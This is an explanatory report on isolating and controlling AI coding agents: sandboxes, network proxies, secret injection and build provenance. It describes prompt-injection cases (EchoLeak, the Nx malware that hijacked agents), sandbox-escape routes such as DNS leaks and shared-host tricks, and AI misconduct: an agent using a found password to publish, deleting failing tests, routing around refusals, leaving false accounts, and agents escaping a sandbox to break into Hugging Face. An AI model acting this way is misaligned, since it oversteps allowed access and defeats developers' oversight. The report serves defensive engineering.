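# Sandboxing and Reproducible Builds for Code Written or Compiled by AI Tools

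## How AI tools write, run and build code, and where controls can act

Sandboxing and reproducible builds both limit how much people have to trust a piece of software. A sandbox restricts which files, networks and system functions the code inside it can reach. A build turns source code into software that a computer can run or install, and it is reproducible if anyone who repeats it with the same source, environment and instructions gets a bit-for-bit identical result. Outsiders can then check that a published program came from the source its makers show. Engineers developed both techniques for code that people wrote by hand.

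An AI coding agent is a language model with tools that let it read and edit files, run commands and act on the results. It runs code while writing it, often before anyone has read any of it. Agents now write most of the code at some companies, if the companies' own figures are right.

### How much code AI tools write

AI generated 25% of Google's new code in October 2024, 50% by the fall of 2025 and 75% in April 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*, which adds that human developers then review the code. In Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026), Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, describes engineers who now supervise teams of agents, where they used to prompt a model for completions. By October, Pichai was calling the figure "meaningless" because, he said, AI now deeply influences every part of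 the code that Google touches, according to Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in its filing for a stock-market listing that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026, according to Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a share of more than 80% for May 2026, and low single digits before February 2025, when the company first released its coding agent, Claude Code.

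The apparent rise from 80% in May to 90% in September may be real, but some of it could come from a change in what Anthropic counted. The May figure counted lines merged into production that the company could trace to Claude. Anthropic noted at the time that its leaders already estimated 90% or more with scripts and experimental code included. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that there is no definition of a "contribution" for the September figure.

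The output figures have the same problem. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. For the third quarter, the filing gives an average of more than 45 times. An average can be far above the typical figure if a few engineers run very large numbers of agents, and the filing counts contributed code, which may not be the same as merged code. Anthropic acknowledges that lines of code measure quantity over quality, and that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

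All of these numbers are self-reported by companies that sell the tools. According to Infobae, Anthropic warns in its filing that outside parties have not verified several of its operating metrics. Nobody has measured AI's share of code across the whole industry. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) cites a survey in which 1,149 technology professionals estimated, on average, that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. Sonar, which ran the survey, sells code-checking tools, and "significantly assisted" is a broad category.

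### One change, from request to release

Suppose a volunteer maintains a small library, written in a compiled language such as C or Rust, that other programs call to convert text like "14 July 2026, 09:00, Paris" into a date and time. A user reports that the result is an hour off in summer. The maintainer gives the report to an AI coding agent and asks for a fix.

The model inside the agent only produces text. A program around it, which developers often call a harness, finds requests in that text to open a file or run a command, carries them out, and returns the results to the model, which then produces the next step. Fixing a small bug may take dozens of these cycles. Every action passes through ordinary software outside the model, so a control can act there whether or not the model follows its instructions.

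The agent starts by reading the library's source code, the text that programmers write and other tools translate into something a machine can run. It finds the bug, which is that the library applies the winter time difference for Paris all year. Governments change the rules for summer time, so the agent uses an existing package of time-zone tables instead of writing the rules in by hand. That package is a dependency, outside code that a program needs in order to build or run.

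Adding the dependency takes one line in a configuration file. A package manager, the tool that fetches dependencies, then downloads the package from a public registry along with anything that package depends on, and some package managers also run scripts that come with the download. The maintainer asked for a change to perhaps ten lines of date arithmetic, but the machine may now contain several thousand lines of code written by strangers.

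Then the agent runs the tests. A test is a small program that calls the library with a known input and compares the result with the correct one, so running the tests also runs the library, the agent's edits and the new dependency. Unless something restricts it, all of this code runs with the agent's permissions, which are often those of the developer who started the agent.

After the tests pass and the maintainer reviews and accepts the change, the work moves to another machine. Continuous integration is the practice of automatically building and testing every change when it reaches the shared code. The build platform is the service that does this, and it often produces the released version too. It fetches the source and dependencies and starts the build. A compiler translates the source files into machine code, a linker joins the pieces into a single file, and a packaging tool adds the version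 number and other details. The compiler, linker and other build tools make up the toolchain. The resulting package, which users install, is called the artifact.

Users almost never see the steps between the source code and the machine code they download from a registry. They cannot realistically compare the two by eye, so they rely on two pieces of cryptography.

A digest is a short value that a hash function computes from a file. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces a 256-bit digest for a file of any size, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters. In practice, changing a single bit of the file changes the digest completely, and nobody knows a feasible way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 digest. Two people can therefore check that they have the same file by comparing digests.

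A digital signature ties a digest to a key. The publisher computes the signature with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this file. The signature doesn't show how the file was built. If someone tampered with the compiler before the build began, the altered package still gets a valid signature.

### Writing, running and translating

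In this story the AI tool did two different jobs, and they carry different risks. It wrote source code, and it ran commands.

If an agent writes a bad line of code, it has no effect until someone runs it, and a reviewer or a test may catch it first. A command the agent runs takes effect immediately, with whatever access the agent has on that machine. Reviewing the final code change doesn't protect against earlier commands that left no trace in the code.

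AI tools have only recently begun to run code as well as write it. Describing its own practice, Anthropic says its employees copied short snippets from a chatbot in 2023 to 2025, then used agents that edited whole files, and now use agents that run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents. It dates the first upturn in its engineers' output to 2025, when Claude began to run code instead of suggesting it for someone to paste. If the ability to run code explains that upturn, it is a large part of what makes these tools useful, and few people will use a control that simply removes it.

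The third job is translating or compiling code. An agent might port the date library from C to Rust, or do a compiler's work by turning a program directly into lower-level code. Infobae lists translation between programming languages among the things programmers use Claude for. According to The Decoder's account of Pichai's post, agents and engineers at Google finished a related task, a complex code migration, six times faster than would have been possible a year earlier. Translation differs from the other jobs because a finished original already exists, and the output is supposed to behave the same way. An ordinary compiler follows fixed rules that people can inspect and test over years. A language model may produce different output on two runs over the same input, and any of those outputs may behave differently from the original in a case that no test covers.

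### Three causes of harm

Ordinary mistakes are probably the most common cause of harm. An agent might fix a summer time bug in a way that works for Paris but not for Sydney, where summer time runs across the new year. That error goes into the build artifact and reaches users. An agent clearing out temporary files might also delete the parent of the intended directory, which does damage on the developer's machine before any build takes place.

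Mistakes are getting rarer, at least by the companies' own measures. Anthropic put Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks at 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A session counted as a success if another instance of Claude judged that the agent had clearly done the job without corrections. About one in four sessions on these tasks therefore fell short, though a person may well have fixed the result afterwards. Pichai says in the Hindustan Times report that Google has seen a one-third reduction in rollbacks, in which developers restore an earlier version after something breaks. The total number of mistakes could still rise if the volume of code grows faster than the rate of mistakes falls.

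Outsiders can also cause harm, and they have two routes when a developer uses an agent. The older route is a compromised dependency. An attacker gains control of the time-zone package, or of a package it depends on, and adds hostile code, which then runs on the developer's machine during the tests and on users' machines after the release. This attack doesn't require AI, but an agent that adds packages freely creates more opportunities for it.

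The newer route is prompt injection, in which someone puts text into material that an AI system reads and the system follows that text as an instruction. It works because a language model receives both its instructions and the material it reads as text, with no reliable mark to tell them apart. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes direct injection, where the attacker is the user typing the prompt, from indirect injection, where the attacker supplies third-party material that the agent processes. Indirect injection is the main worry for a coding agent. While fixing the date bug, the agent might read material that the maintainer doesn't control, such as a stranger's bug report, the time-zone package's documentation or source comments, or a web page about daylight saving.

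EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that became public in mid-2025, allowed text in an incoming email to make the assistant send out sensitive data without any action by the user, Chhabra and colleagues report. The attack was possible only because the assistant treated a stranger's message as a source of instructions and could both read private data and send it outside. Training a model to resist planted instructions addresses only how it treats messages. Controls on what it can read and where it can send data belong in the software around it.

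Chhabra and colleagues cite one study in which 94.4% of leading agents were vulnerable to prompt injection, and another in which adaptive attacks had a 50% success rate against eight defences for indirect prompt injection. The 94.4% is a share of agents, not of attempts, and both studies tested models that are now old, so neither figure predicts how a current agent would perform. The results still suggest caution about any design that is safe only if the model recognises every attack.

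The survey also includes unintentional prompt injection, in which a badly worded request overrides the system's standing instructions or a long conversation gradually leads the agent away from its task. Because no attacker is involved, this seems better classed with ordinary mistakes.

An agent can also exceed its task without anyone pushing it to. For example, if the release step fails because the agent has no password for the registry, the maintainer would want it to stop and ask. It might instead search the machine, find the maintainer's own password in a settings file, and publish the package. The agent would then have pursued its goal beyond what anyone had allowed, without introducing a bug or following a stranger's instructions.

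Anthropic lists this hazard first among the 88 risk factors in its filing. It says its models have behaved in unintended ways, including by "taking harmful actions that no user or third party directed", as quoted in Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Lawyers write risk factors broadly to protect the company from later lawsuits, and the sentence doesn't show how often this happens. Still, it covers past as well as possible future behaviour, and a company about to sell shares has little reason to invent past misbehaviour.

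An honest mistake, a planted instruction and an agent's evasion of a restriction can all have the same visible result, such as a deleted directory, but the agent's own account is not equally reliable in each case. An agent that made an honest mistake will usually leave a log that helps someone find it. An agent that followed a planted instruction or got around a restriction may leave an incomplete or false account, and it may also try another method when one fails. A control that has to work in all three cases therefore needs to run outside the agent and use evidence that the agent cannot edit.

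### Four questions

While the agent works on the date library, the main concern is what the code can touch when it runs. If the tests run in a sandbox that contains only the library, there are no passwords for a hostile time-zone package to steal, and a mistaken deletion destroys only a copy. The sandbox limits the damage whether the cause is malice or error. Sandboxes can range from operating-system restrictions to a separate virtual machine, and the strength of the barrier varies accordingly.

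The configuration file names a time-zone package, but the same name can point to different files on different days. After the maintainer accepts the change, the build platform may therefore download a different version from the one the agent tested. A hermetic build prevents this because it can read only the inputs declared for it, each fixed by its digest.

Even with every input fixed, a user has only the publisher's word that the package in the registry came from that build. Someone who repeats the build and gets an identical digest has strong evidence that the package matches its source, without having to trust the machine that made the published copy. The evidence is weaker if both builds used the same corrupted compiler.

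A project may have good reason to refuse an artifact that an agent built on the maintainer's laptop with the maintainer's password, even if it is identical to one from the build platform. Provenance is a record of where and how an artifact was built, and from what inputs. A registry or user can use this record to refuse such artifacts automatically.

A package can pass all four checks and still get the time in Sydney wrong by an hour. If the agent wrote the error into the source, a hermetic, reproducible build with correct provenance delivers it unchanged to every user. Tests and reviewers have to catch such errors, and human review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic as the volume of code has grown.

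## Isolating the code an AI tool runs

Without a sandbox, the date library's tests run with the maintainer's permissions, so they can read any file the maintainer can read, including source code from unrelated projects and the keys for logging in to other servers. They can also change or delete those files, start more programs and connect to any address on the internet. The tests can do this without exploiting a flaw in the system, because ordinary file permissions protect a computer's users from one another, and the tests run as the same user as the maintainer.

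A single task can involve dozens of commands a minute (Wang and Zheng, *Sandlock*, 2026), more than most people could read carefully.

Many developers still run agents without a sandbox. In *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) surveyed 68 people who use coding agents. Only 26 currently ran the agent in a sandbox, and 35 had never used one, mostly because they had never considered it. The survey was informal. Prasakis recruited through professional contacts, a start-up community and university forums, and a third of the respondents worked in security, so sandbox use among developers in general could well be lower.

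### Rules for a single process

A program must make a system call to reach the disk or the network. A system call is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system that controls the hardware. To open a file, for example, the program passes a path to the kernel and gets back either a handle to the file or an error. Each kind of sandbox changes what happens to these calls.

The lightest sandboxes run the program on the machine's own kernel and use rules to restrict what it can do. On Linux, a small tool called bubblewrap starts a program inside new namespaces. A namespace gives a process its own version of something that programs normally share, such as the directory tree, the list of running processes or the network connections. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, describes how OpenAI's coding agent, Codex,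 uses bubblewrap. The whole disk is read-only for the commands Codex runs, except for the project directory and any others the user has opened for writing. Each command also gets an empty network namespace and its own process list.

Suppose the time-zone package is hostile. During the tests it tries to edit the maintainer's start-up scripts, but the kernel returns an error because the disk is read-only outside the project. It also tries to send a file to a server, but there is no network connection. The tests still pass because they only need to write inside the project.

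Namespaces control what a process can reach, but every system call is still available to it. A second Linux feature, seccomp, runs a filter on each call that a process or its children make. The filter can check the call's number and any plain numerical arguments. It can't safely check a file path, because the argument is the address of the memory that holds the path, and another thread could change the contents after the check but before the kernel uses it. So seccomp can ban a dangerous call altogether but is a poor way to protect a particular file.

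Landlock fills that gap. It lets a process without administrator rights give up access to everything except the directories it names, and neither the process nor its children can regain it. Later versions also cover network ports and some communication between processes. Wang and Zheng's tool, Sandlock, combines Landlock and seccomp with a supervisor, a separate process outside the sandbox that handles decisions nobody can make in advance. If the tests try to connect to a server, the supervisor copies the address, checks the copy and uses that copy to connect, so hostile code can't swap in another address after the check. Sandlock can also collect all file changes in a separate layer, which the user keeps or discards at the end, so a mistaken deletion doesn't affect the original files unless the user keeps the changes.

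Wang and Zheng ran ten checks on Sandlock, such as trying to read a forbidden file or use too much memory, and it behaved correctly in all of them. However, they wrote both the tool and the checks. Fixed cases like these show that the rules work as intended, but not how well they would stop someone looking for a way around them.

On a Mac, the built-in Seatbelt framework does the same job. A profile lists what a program may do, and the kernel enforces it.

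With any of these tools, the maintainer has to trust the host's kernel, the program that sets up the restrictions, and whoever wrote the rules. If a permitted system call can trigger a flaw in the kernel, the sandboxed code may gain the kernel's powers and control of the whole machine. Wang and Zheng exclude kernel flaws from the threats that Sandlock addresses. They recommend a small virtual machine for hostile code from many customers on one server.

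### Containers

A container combines namespaces, a seccomp filter, and limits on memory and processor time with an image, which is a ready-made directory tree containing its own programs and libraries. Inside a container, the date library's tests run with the image's compiler and an empty home directory. The maintainer's login keys aren't in the container unless someone has deliberately shared the directory that holds them. Codex's bubblewrap set-up prevents the command from changing files elsewhere on the disk but still lets it read many of them, so a container with access to only the project directory usually hides more.

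A container offers little protection against a kernel flaw. Podala Narasimha (2026) notes in *Containing the Autonomous Operator* that all containers on a machine share the host's kernel, and a single vulnerability there can be enough to escape. The maintainer also has to trust the service that starts the containers, which runs with administrator rights in Docker's most common set-up.

### A kernel that runs as an ordinary program

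Google's gVisor puts a second kernel between the container and the host. *Securing Operating Systems Through Fine-grained Kernel Access Limitation for IoT Systems* (2025) describes its two parts, the Sentry and the Gofer. The Sentry imitates a Linux kernel and handles most of the container's system calls itself. The Gofer passes requests for files to the host.

When the tests open a file, the Sentry receives the call and the Gofer fetches the file, so the test program never calls the host's kernel directly. The host's kernel still does part of the work, but it receives only the calls that gVisor makes, so hostile code can't reach a flaw in a rarely used system call that gVisor never makes. A flaw in the Sentry would let hostile code escape from the container into the Sentry's process, but the code would then probably need a second flaw to take over the host.

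With gVisor, the maintainer has to trust the Sentry and a smaller part of the host's kernel. *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) rates gVisor's isolation below that of a full virtual machine because gVisor still relies on that part of the kernel.

### Small virtual machines

A virtual machine has its own kernel, the guest kernel, which modern processors can isolate from the host's kernel in hardware. Firecracker is a small virtual machine monitor, the program on the host that starts a virtual machine and provides its disk and network. It runs on top of KVM, the part of Linux that uses the processor's virtualisation features, as *The Computer System Trail* (2026) explains. Kata Containers uses the same principle, giving each container its own lightweight virtual machine.

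In a small virtual machine, the tests' request to open a file goes to the guest kernel, which reads from a virtual disk. The host never handles the test program's system calls. If hostile code exploits a flaw in the guest kernel, it gains control of only the guest. To reach the host, it must also exploit a flaw in the monitor, KVM or the processor, which together offer much less to attack than a full kernel with its hundreds of system calls. Prasakis notes that Amazon runs its customers' code in Firecracker and that several commercial services for AI agents also use small virtual machines. Prasakis rates containers as weaker than these machines but leaves open whether Seatbelt is also weaker, because the answer depends on the attacker.

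A sandbox does not protect what the user puts inside it. SideKernel, Prasakis's own tool for the Mac, runs the agent in a small virtual machine but shares the current directory with it, and Prasakis explicitly accepts the risk that the agent may destroy anything there. Running the date library in a virtual machine protects the rest of the laptop, but the library still needs a backup. A sandbox can also fail. Prasakis cites a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents got past several layers of control, left their sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

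### What current coding agents do

The table below shows how the eleven agents that Barbaste and colleagues studied isolate the commands they run. It is based on the agents' source code as of July 2026, except that the defaults for Codex and Claude Code come from their developers' documentation.

| Agent | Isolation of commands |
|---|---|
| Codex (OpenAI) | On by default: bubblewrap on Linux, Seatbelt on macOS, processes with reduced rights on Windows |
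| Gemini CLI (Google) | Built in: Docker, bubblewrap, gVisor or LXC containers on Linux, Seatbelt on macOS, processes with reduced rights on Windows |
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | Optional: bubblewrap on Linux, Seatbelt on macOS |
| OpenHands | Workspaces in containers or on remote machines |
| Mini-SWE-Agent | The user's choice of Docker, Singularity or bubblewrap |
| Hermes | None for commands on the user's machine; containers and remote machines available |
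| Pi | None built in; available through extensions |
| Mistral Vibe, OpenCode, Aider, OpenClaw | None |

Five of the eleven tools come with no sandbox, and Hermes has none for commands it runs locally. Hermes and OpenCode are both very large programs, so a lack of resources doesn't explain these omissions. Barbaste and colleagues conclude that a built-in sandbox is a choice, though one that takes thousands of lines of code.

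Rombaut (2026) examined 13 open-source agents in *Inside the Scaffold* and, unlike Barbaste and colleagues, lists isolation among the features on which designs converge. The difference between the two samples may explain most of the disagreement. Many of Rombaut's agents compete on benchmarks, where a program must work on many unfamiliar projects and containers are the convenient way to do it. Barbaste and colleagues included more tools that developers run on their own laptops. They also covered Claude Code, using a copy of its source that had circulated, while Rombaut left it out because Anthropic doesn't publish the code.

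Pi's developers defend its lack of a sandbox as a security decision, arguing in their documentation that a partial one "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". The warning about false confidence is fair, but it seems a weak reason to have no barrier at all, because users who know the limits of a partial sandbox are still safer with one. The argument is strongest when users don't know about the sandbox's gaps.

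Claude Code's sandbox has gaps of this sort, which Anthropic documents in *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*. The user has to turn the sandbox on. Once it is on, shell commands can write only to the working directory, and the user has to approve each new network destination. By default, commands can still read almost the entire disk, including files that hold passwords and keys (see the next section).

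Other parts of the session run outside the sandbox. Claude Code's built-in tools for reading and editing files run directly on the host, subject to permission rules. So do hooks (scripts that run automatically at set moments, such as after every edit) and the tool servers users add to give the agent extra abilities. For example, a server that looks up bug reports runs with the maintainer's full permissions even while the tests run in a sandbox. Anthropic's newer guidance says the command sandbox alone isn't enough for fully unattended work. It recommends running all of Claude Code inside a container, a virtual machine or a wrapper that applies the same Seatbelt or bubblewrap rules to the entire program.

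Codex, by contrast, restricts the agent by default. In the normal permissions mode, the restrictions automatically cover both the agent's own file operations and the commands it starts, according to OpenAI's *Sandbox*. On the user's machine, they block network access and writing outside the project, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Any process that a command starts is under the same limits. In the cloud version, Codex works in containers that OpenAI manages. OpenAI had to develop its own sandbox for Windows, which had no ready equivalent of Seatbelt or bubblewrap.

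A user can also lose the protection by accident. If a required package is missing or the platform isn't supported, Claude Code displays a warning and by default runs commands without a sandbox, so a maintainer who moves to a new laptop and overlooks the warning is unprotected. Administrators can change a setting so that Claude Code refuses to start instead. On Linux, Codex falls back on a bundled helper if bubblewrap is missing, and warns the user if the helper can't create the namespaces it needs. Ubuntu, for example, has by default blocked bubblewrap from creating namespaces since version 24.04. Sandlock always refuses to run on a kernel that is too old to enforce its rules, which is safer but may lead developers with deadlines to uninstall it.

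Claude Code also lets the agent retry a command outside the sandbox, with the user's approval, if the sandbox caused it to fail. An organisation can turn off these retries for all its developers, but it can't stop them from adding to the list of commands that always run outside the sandbox.

### What isolation costs

Suppose fixing the date library takes 200 commands. The agent could run them all in one sandbox or start a fresh one for each command. The difference in time depends on how long a sandbox takes to start. The table gives starting times from Wang and Zheng's comparison and from *Goldilocks Isolation* (2025), which measured the full time to start a container with the image already on the machine. The last column shows the starting time multiplied by 200.

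| Isolation | Figures from | One sandbox for the task | One sandbox per command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandlock | Wang and Zheng | 0.006 s | 1.2 s |
| bubblewrap | Wang and Zheng | 0.03 s | 6 s |
| Firecracker | Wang and Zheng | 0.1 s | 20 s |
| gVisor | Wang and Zheng | 0.2 s | 40 s |
| Docker | Wang and Zheng | 0.3 s | 60 s |
| Docker | *Goldilocks Isolation* | 0.57 s | 114 s |
| gVisor | *Goldilocks Isolation* | 0.68 s | 136 s |
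| Kata Containers | *Goldilocks Isolation* | 1.9 s | 380 s |
| Firecracker | *Goldilocks Isolation* | 2.4 s | 480 s |

Firecracker starts faster than Docker in one set of measurements but takes four times as long in the other. This is probably because the 0.1-second figure covers only the start of the virtual machine, while *Goldilocks Isolation* also counts starting the container inside it. An agent needs the container, so the longer time is closer to what a user would experience. Both papers also promote their own systems, which look better when competitors are slower.

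Starting one sandbox for the whole task adds at most a few seconds. Starting one for each command adds more time, but the agent also spends time waiting for the model. Wang and Zheng put a model call at 0.1 to 10 seconds. If each of the 200 steps needs one 3-second call, the agent waits ten minutes in total. Starting a new bubblewrap sandbox for every command adds 1% to that, while starting a new Firecracker machine adds 80%, using the slower figure.

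Running every command in one sandbox uses fewer resources, but it lets a hostile package introduced by one command tamper with the results of later commands. Using a new sandbox for each command removes the package's running processes, but the project directory has to carry over, along with anything the package wrote there.

The times in the table assume that the necessary software is already on the machine. In *Readie*, Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) report that when it wasn't, a sandbox with three large Python packages took 17.4 seconds to become ready, including 15 seconds to download and unpack the packages. Nobody can simply prepare the right image in advance, because agents choose each step after seeing the result of the last. In 30.8% of the 6,833 sessions analysed in *Readie*, the agent needed new packages after its first step.

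Their remedy is to save the memory of a sandbox that has already loaded its packages, and to start new sandboxes from this snapshot. They found that the time to restore one follows a simple rule:

restoring time = 0.32 s + 0.0031 s × size of the snapshot in megabytes

A snapshot of 100 megabytes therefore takes about 0.63 seconds. Loading a package that isn't in the snapshot adds more time, which in one example was over 13 seconds for PyTorch, a large machine-learning library. Including a package speeds up the tasks that use it but slows down all the others, so Sivaraman and colleagues keep several small snapshots and choose the best one for each task. This made sandboxes start 3 to 22 times faster than existing methods with the same storage space.

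Once a sandbox is running, process-level rules slow programs very little. Redis, a popular database, handled 75,200 write requests a second under Sandlock and 75,500 without it, a difference within the normal variation between runs. In Docker, it reached about 76% of full speed. Network messages that Sandlock's supervisor has to check are slower, with a round trip taking 55 millionths of a second instead of 20, but the delay is negligible compared with the time a call to a model takes.

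gVisor is slower on work that makes many system calls, because each one passes through the Sentry. Compiling a program and running its tests involves opening and reading thousands of small files, so this is a real drawback for coding agents.

Memory slowdowns show up mainly when many sandboxes share a server. *Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025) ran a memory benchmark alongside up to seven other busy workloads. gVisor was slower from the start because it translates every memory address twice. Ordinary containers slowed down as workloads were added, because they all share one kernel's memory manager. Firecracker took longer at first, while it set up the guest's memory, then kept a steady speed regardless of the other workloads. A company that runs hundreds of agents on shared servers may gain more from that steady speed than it loses in startup time, while a developer with one agent on a laptop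 would hardly notice.

Sandboxes can stop tools from working, which can be a bigger nuisance than lost speed. Docker's own command doesn't work inside Claude Code's sandbox, and on a Mac the command-line tools for GitHub and Google Cloud may fail to verify secure connections. Anthropic advises users to run these tools outside the sandbox, where they have the user's full permissions again. gVisor lacks some system calls, so some programs that run in Docker don't run in it. Most everyday tools still work, though. Wang and Zheng ran Python, Node and the build tool make unmodified in Sandlock after allowing access to a few temporary directories.

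Sandboxes also take up people's time. Of the 33 current or former sandbox users in Prasakis's survey, eight had trouble getting network connections to work, eight disliked having to recreate their usual set-up, and seven found it hard or slow to share files with the sandbox. Nine of the 26 current users reported no significant difficulties.

### Approval prompts and automatic review

An agent without a sandbox can still ask the user for permission before each command. This works only if the user reads the requests. Only three of the 16 participants in the study *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) said they read such prompts carefully, and 13 chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss them, a pattern developers call approval fatigue.

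*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't give enough information to judge the command, with some cases in both groups. Because the reports cover only things that went wrong, they can't show how often a prompt prevented damage. They do show that even an attentive user may lack the information to judge a command. For example, a request to run the date library's tests looks harmless, but approving it also approves whatever the time-zone package does during the tests.

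Sandboxes reduce the number of permission prompts because a command that can't do much harm doesn't need approval. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing cut these prompts by 84% in the company's internal use, but doesn't say how many people this covers, over what period, or how Anthropic counted. A large drop is expected, since the sandbox's automatic mode lets commands run without asking. The figure shows how much less often developers were interrupted, but not whether they had fewer accidents.

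Whether fewer approval prompts improve safety depends on which prompts remain. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated payment sessions in which users became more likely to approve with every prompt they saw. When the agent asked only about large amounts and new recipients, attacks succeeded at a rate of 0.31 per session. Most of that, 0.25, came from actions that the rules allowed without a prompt. The exact numbers depend on assumptions about how quickly people tire. A badly configured sandbox creates the same problem when its limits are too wide, because it allows everything within them without a prompt. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) makes correct configuration a condition for automatic approval.

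Developers have also begun to automate the decision. The simplest method compares the text of a command with a list of dangerous patterns. Hermes, which has no local sandbox, blocks twelve kinds of catastrophic command even if the user has turned prompts off. Such a list catches many accidents, but hostile code can evade it by renaming a program or doing the same thing in another way.

A more flexible version uses a second AI model as a reviewer. In May 2026, *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* described screening each action by its risk as the only method claimed to offer both high security and few interruptions, and said that no product used it. By July, Barbaste and colleagues had found AI reviewers in both Codex and Claude Code. In Codex, the reviewer examines the exact action the agent plans to take. If the reviewer doesn't answer in time or its answer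 makes no sense, the command doesn't run.

A reviewer of this kind can catch a harmful command that isn't on any list. But like a human reviewer, it judges the command before it runs and can be wrong about what the command will do. The operating system enforces the sandbox's limits while the program runs, so they apply even if the reviewer misjudged the command. Anthropic describes its classifier as a control on individual actions, not an isolation boundary, and recommends also using a sandbox for unattended work.

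Human approval remains useful because a sandbox can't check whether the user wanted an action. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), several software practitioners described agents that did more than they had asked while staying inside the permitted workspace. The agent fixing the date library could delete the tests for Sydney because they fail. The sandbox would allow this because the tests are in the project directory, but the maintainer would have refused.

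Refusing a command isn't always enough, because agents generally look for another way to finish the task. The user often wants this, for instance when the agent can manage without a password it asked for. But if the maintainer objects to the goal and not just to one command, the refusal needs to include an explanation, or the agent may reach the same result by a route that doesn't trigger a prompt.

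## Network access, credentials and files that cross the sandbox boundary

An agent fixing the date library needs some openings in its sandbox. It has to send text to a model, which usually runs on another company's servers, and download the time-zone package from a public registry. Sending the finished change to the project's code host requires a password or token, and the maintainer needs the edited files back. Hostile code can use each of these openings without breaking through the sandbox itself.

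### A request through the proxy

A common way to control network access is a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that makes connections for the code inside. Claude Code works this way, according to Anthropic's documentation. Commands in the sandbox have no direct route to the internet. When a package manager tries to reach its registry, the proxy checks the hostname against the egress allowlist, the list of network destinations that code in the sandbox may contact. If the registry is on the list, the proxy connects and passes data in both directions. If it isn't, Claude Code asks the user and, if the user approves, adds the host to the list for later commands. A company can turn off these prompts, making hosts missing from its own list unreachable.

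A hostile package can't skip the proxy, because the operating system applies the restriction to every program that a command starts. It may still be able to reach a blocked site, because Claude Code's proxy doesn't decrypt web traffic and checks only the hostname that the program supplies. Large hosting networks serve many sites from the same machines, so a program can sometimes name an allowed site and reach a different one on the same network. Anthropic advises anyone who needs a stronger guarantee to use a proxy that decrypts and inspects the traffic. Programs in the sandbox then have to accept that proxy's certificate, and anyone who takes over the proxy can read everything that passes through it.

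The allowlist also has to cover lookups, in which a program finds the numerical address for a name before connecting. A lookup may travel to a server run by the name's owner, so the name itself can carry information out. Docker Sandboxes, a product that runs coding agents in small virtual machines, checked web requests against its allowlist but forwarded every lookup unchecked, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026). MITRE's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026) lists the flaw as affecting versions from 0.13.0 until the fix in 0.33.0. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends limiting lookups to designated servers to prevent such leaks.

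### What an allowed destination adds

An allowlist entry lets sandboxed code do anything the listed server allows a client to do. If the maintainer allows github.com so that the agent can read source code, the time-zone package can also upload the maintainer's files to an attacker's GitHub account. Anthropic warns about broad entries of this kind. Access to services on the same computer is also a risk. For example, a sandbox that can contact Docker's control socket, which programs use to start and manage containers, effectively has access to the computer outside the sandbox.

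Some services fetch material from other sites on request, so code that can reach one of them may indirectly reach much more of the internet. A flaw in the service then becomes a flaw in the sandbox's boundary. According to @IT's *人が「承認」した無害なコマンドでAIが乗っ取られる コードエディタCursorを襲った“2行の攻撃*, Docker advises developers that blocking everything by default and then adding a long allowlist is closer to allowing everything than it looks.

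A more detailed rule can restrict requests to particular paths on a host, such as one project's downloads. This requires a proxy that can see the whole request, and path matching is easy to get wrong. In November 2026, Docker made path matching in its rules case-insensitive and told users to review any rule that relied on case.

### Keys the agent can use but not read

In August 2025, attackers published hostile versions of Nx, a tool for building software. The code looked for AI agents that the developer had installed and logged in to, and used them to search the machine for secrets. The code did not have to exploit a flaw in the operating system, because the agents could read everything the developer could. The security company GitGuardian counted 2,349 secrets exposed from 1,079 repositories, according to @IT's *手元のAIエージェントを乗っ取る「AI遠隔操作」の手口 開発環境を守る5つの対策*.

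Secrets can also leak without an attacker. An agent may open a settings file to look up a key's name and later copy the key itself into a test or example. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding such leaks, found that AI-assisted code leaked secrets at about twice the rate of other code, though the comparison doesn't show that AI caused the difference. Keeping keys where the agent can't read them guards against both accidental leaks and theft by an attacker.

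Code running in a sandbox may be able to read any key stored there. Daytona, a company that rents out sandboxes, passed each customer's login credential to a process inside the customer's sandboxes. Its standard image also gave users administrator rights without a password, so anyone who could run commands in a sandbox could read the credential and impersonate the customer, according to Daytona's *Security Advisory* (2026). Daytona fixed the flaw the day a researcher reported it. On a developer's own machine, commands in Claude Code's sandbox inherit the environment variables of the session that started them, including any keys stored there, unless the user changes a setting.

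Secret injection keeps the key outside the sandbox. The agent sends its request with no key or a meaningless placeholder. DZone explains that in Docker Sandboxes, the request goes to a proxy on the host, which holds the real key and checks the destination. The proxy has to decrypt the request to add the key, then sends it on over a new encrypted connection. Hostile code could read every file and all the memory in the sandbox without finding the key.

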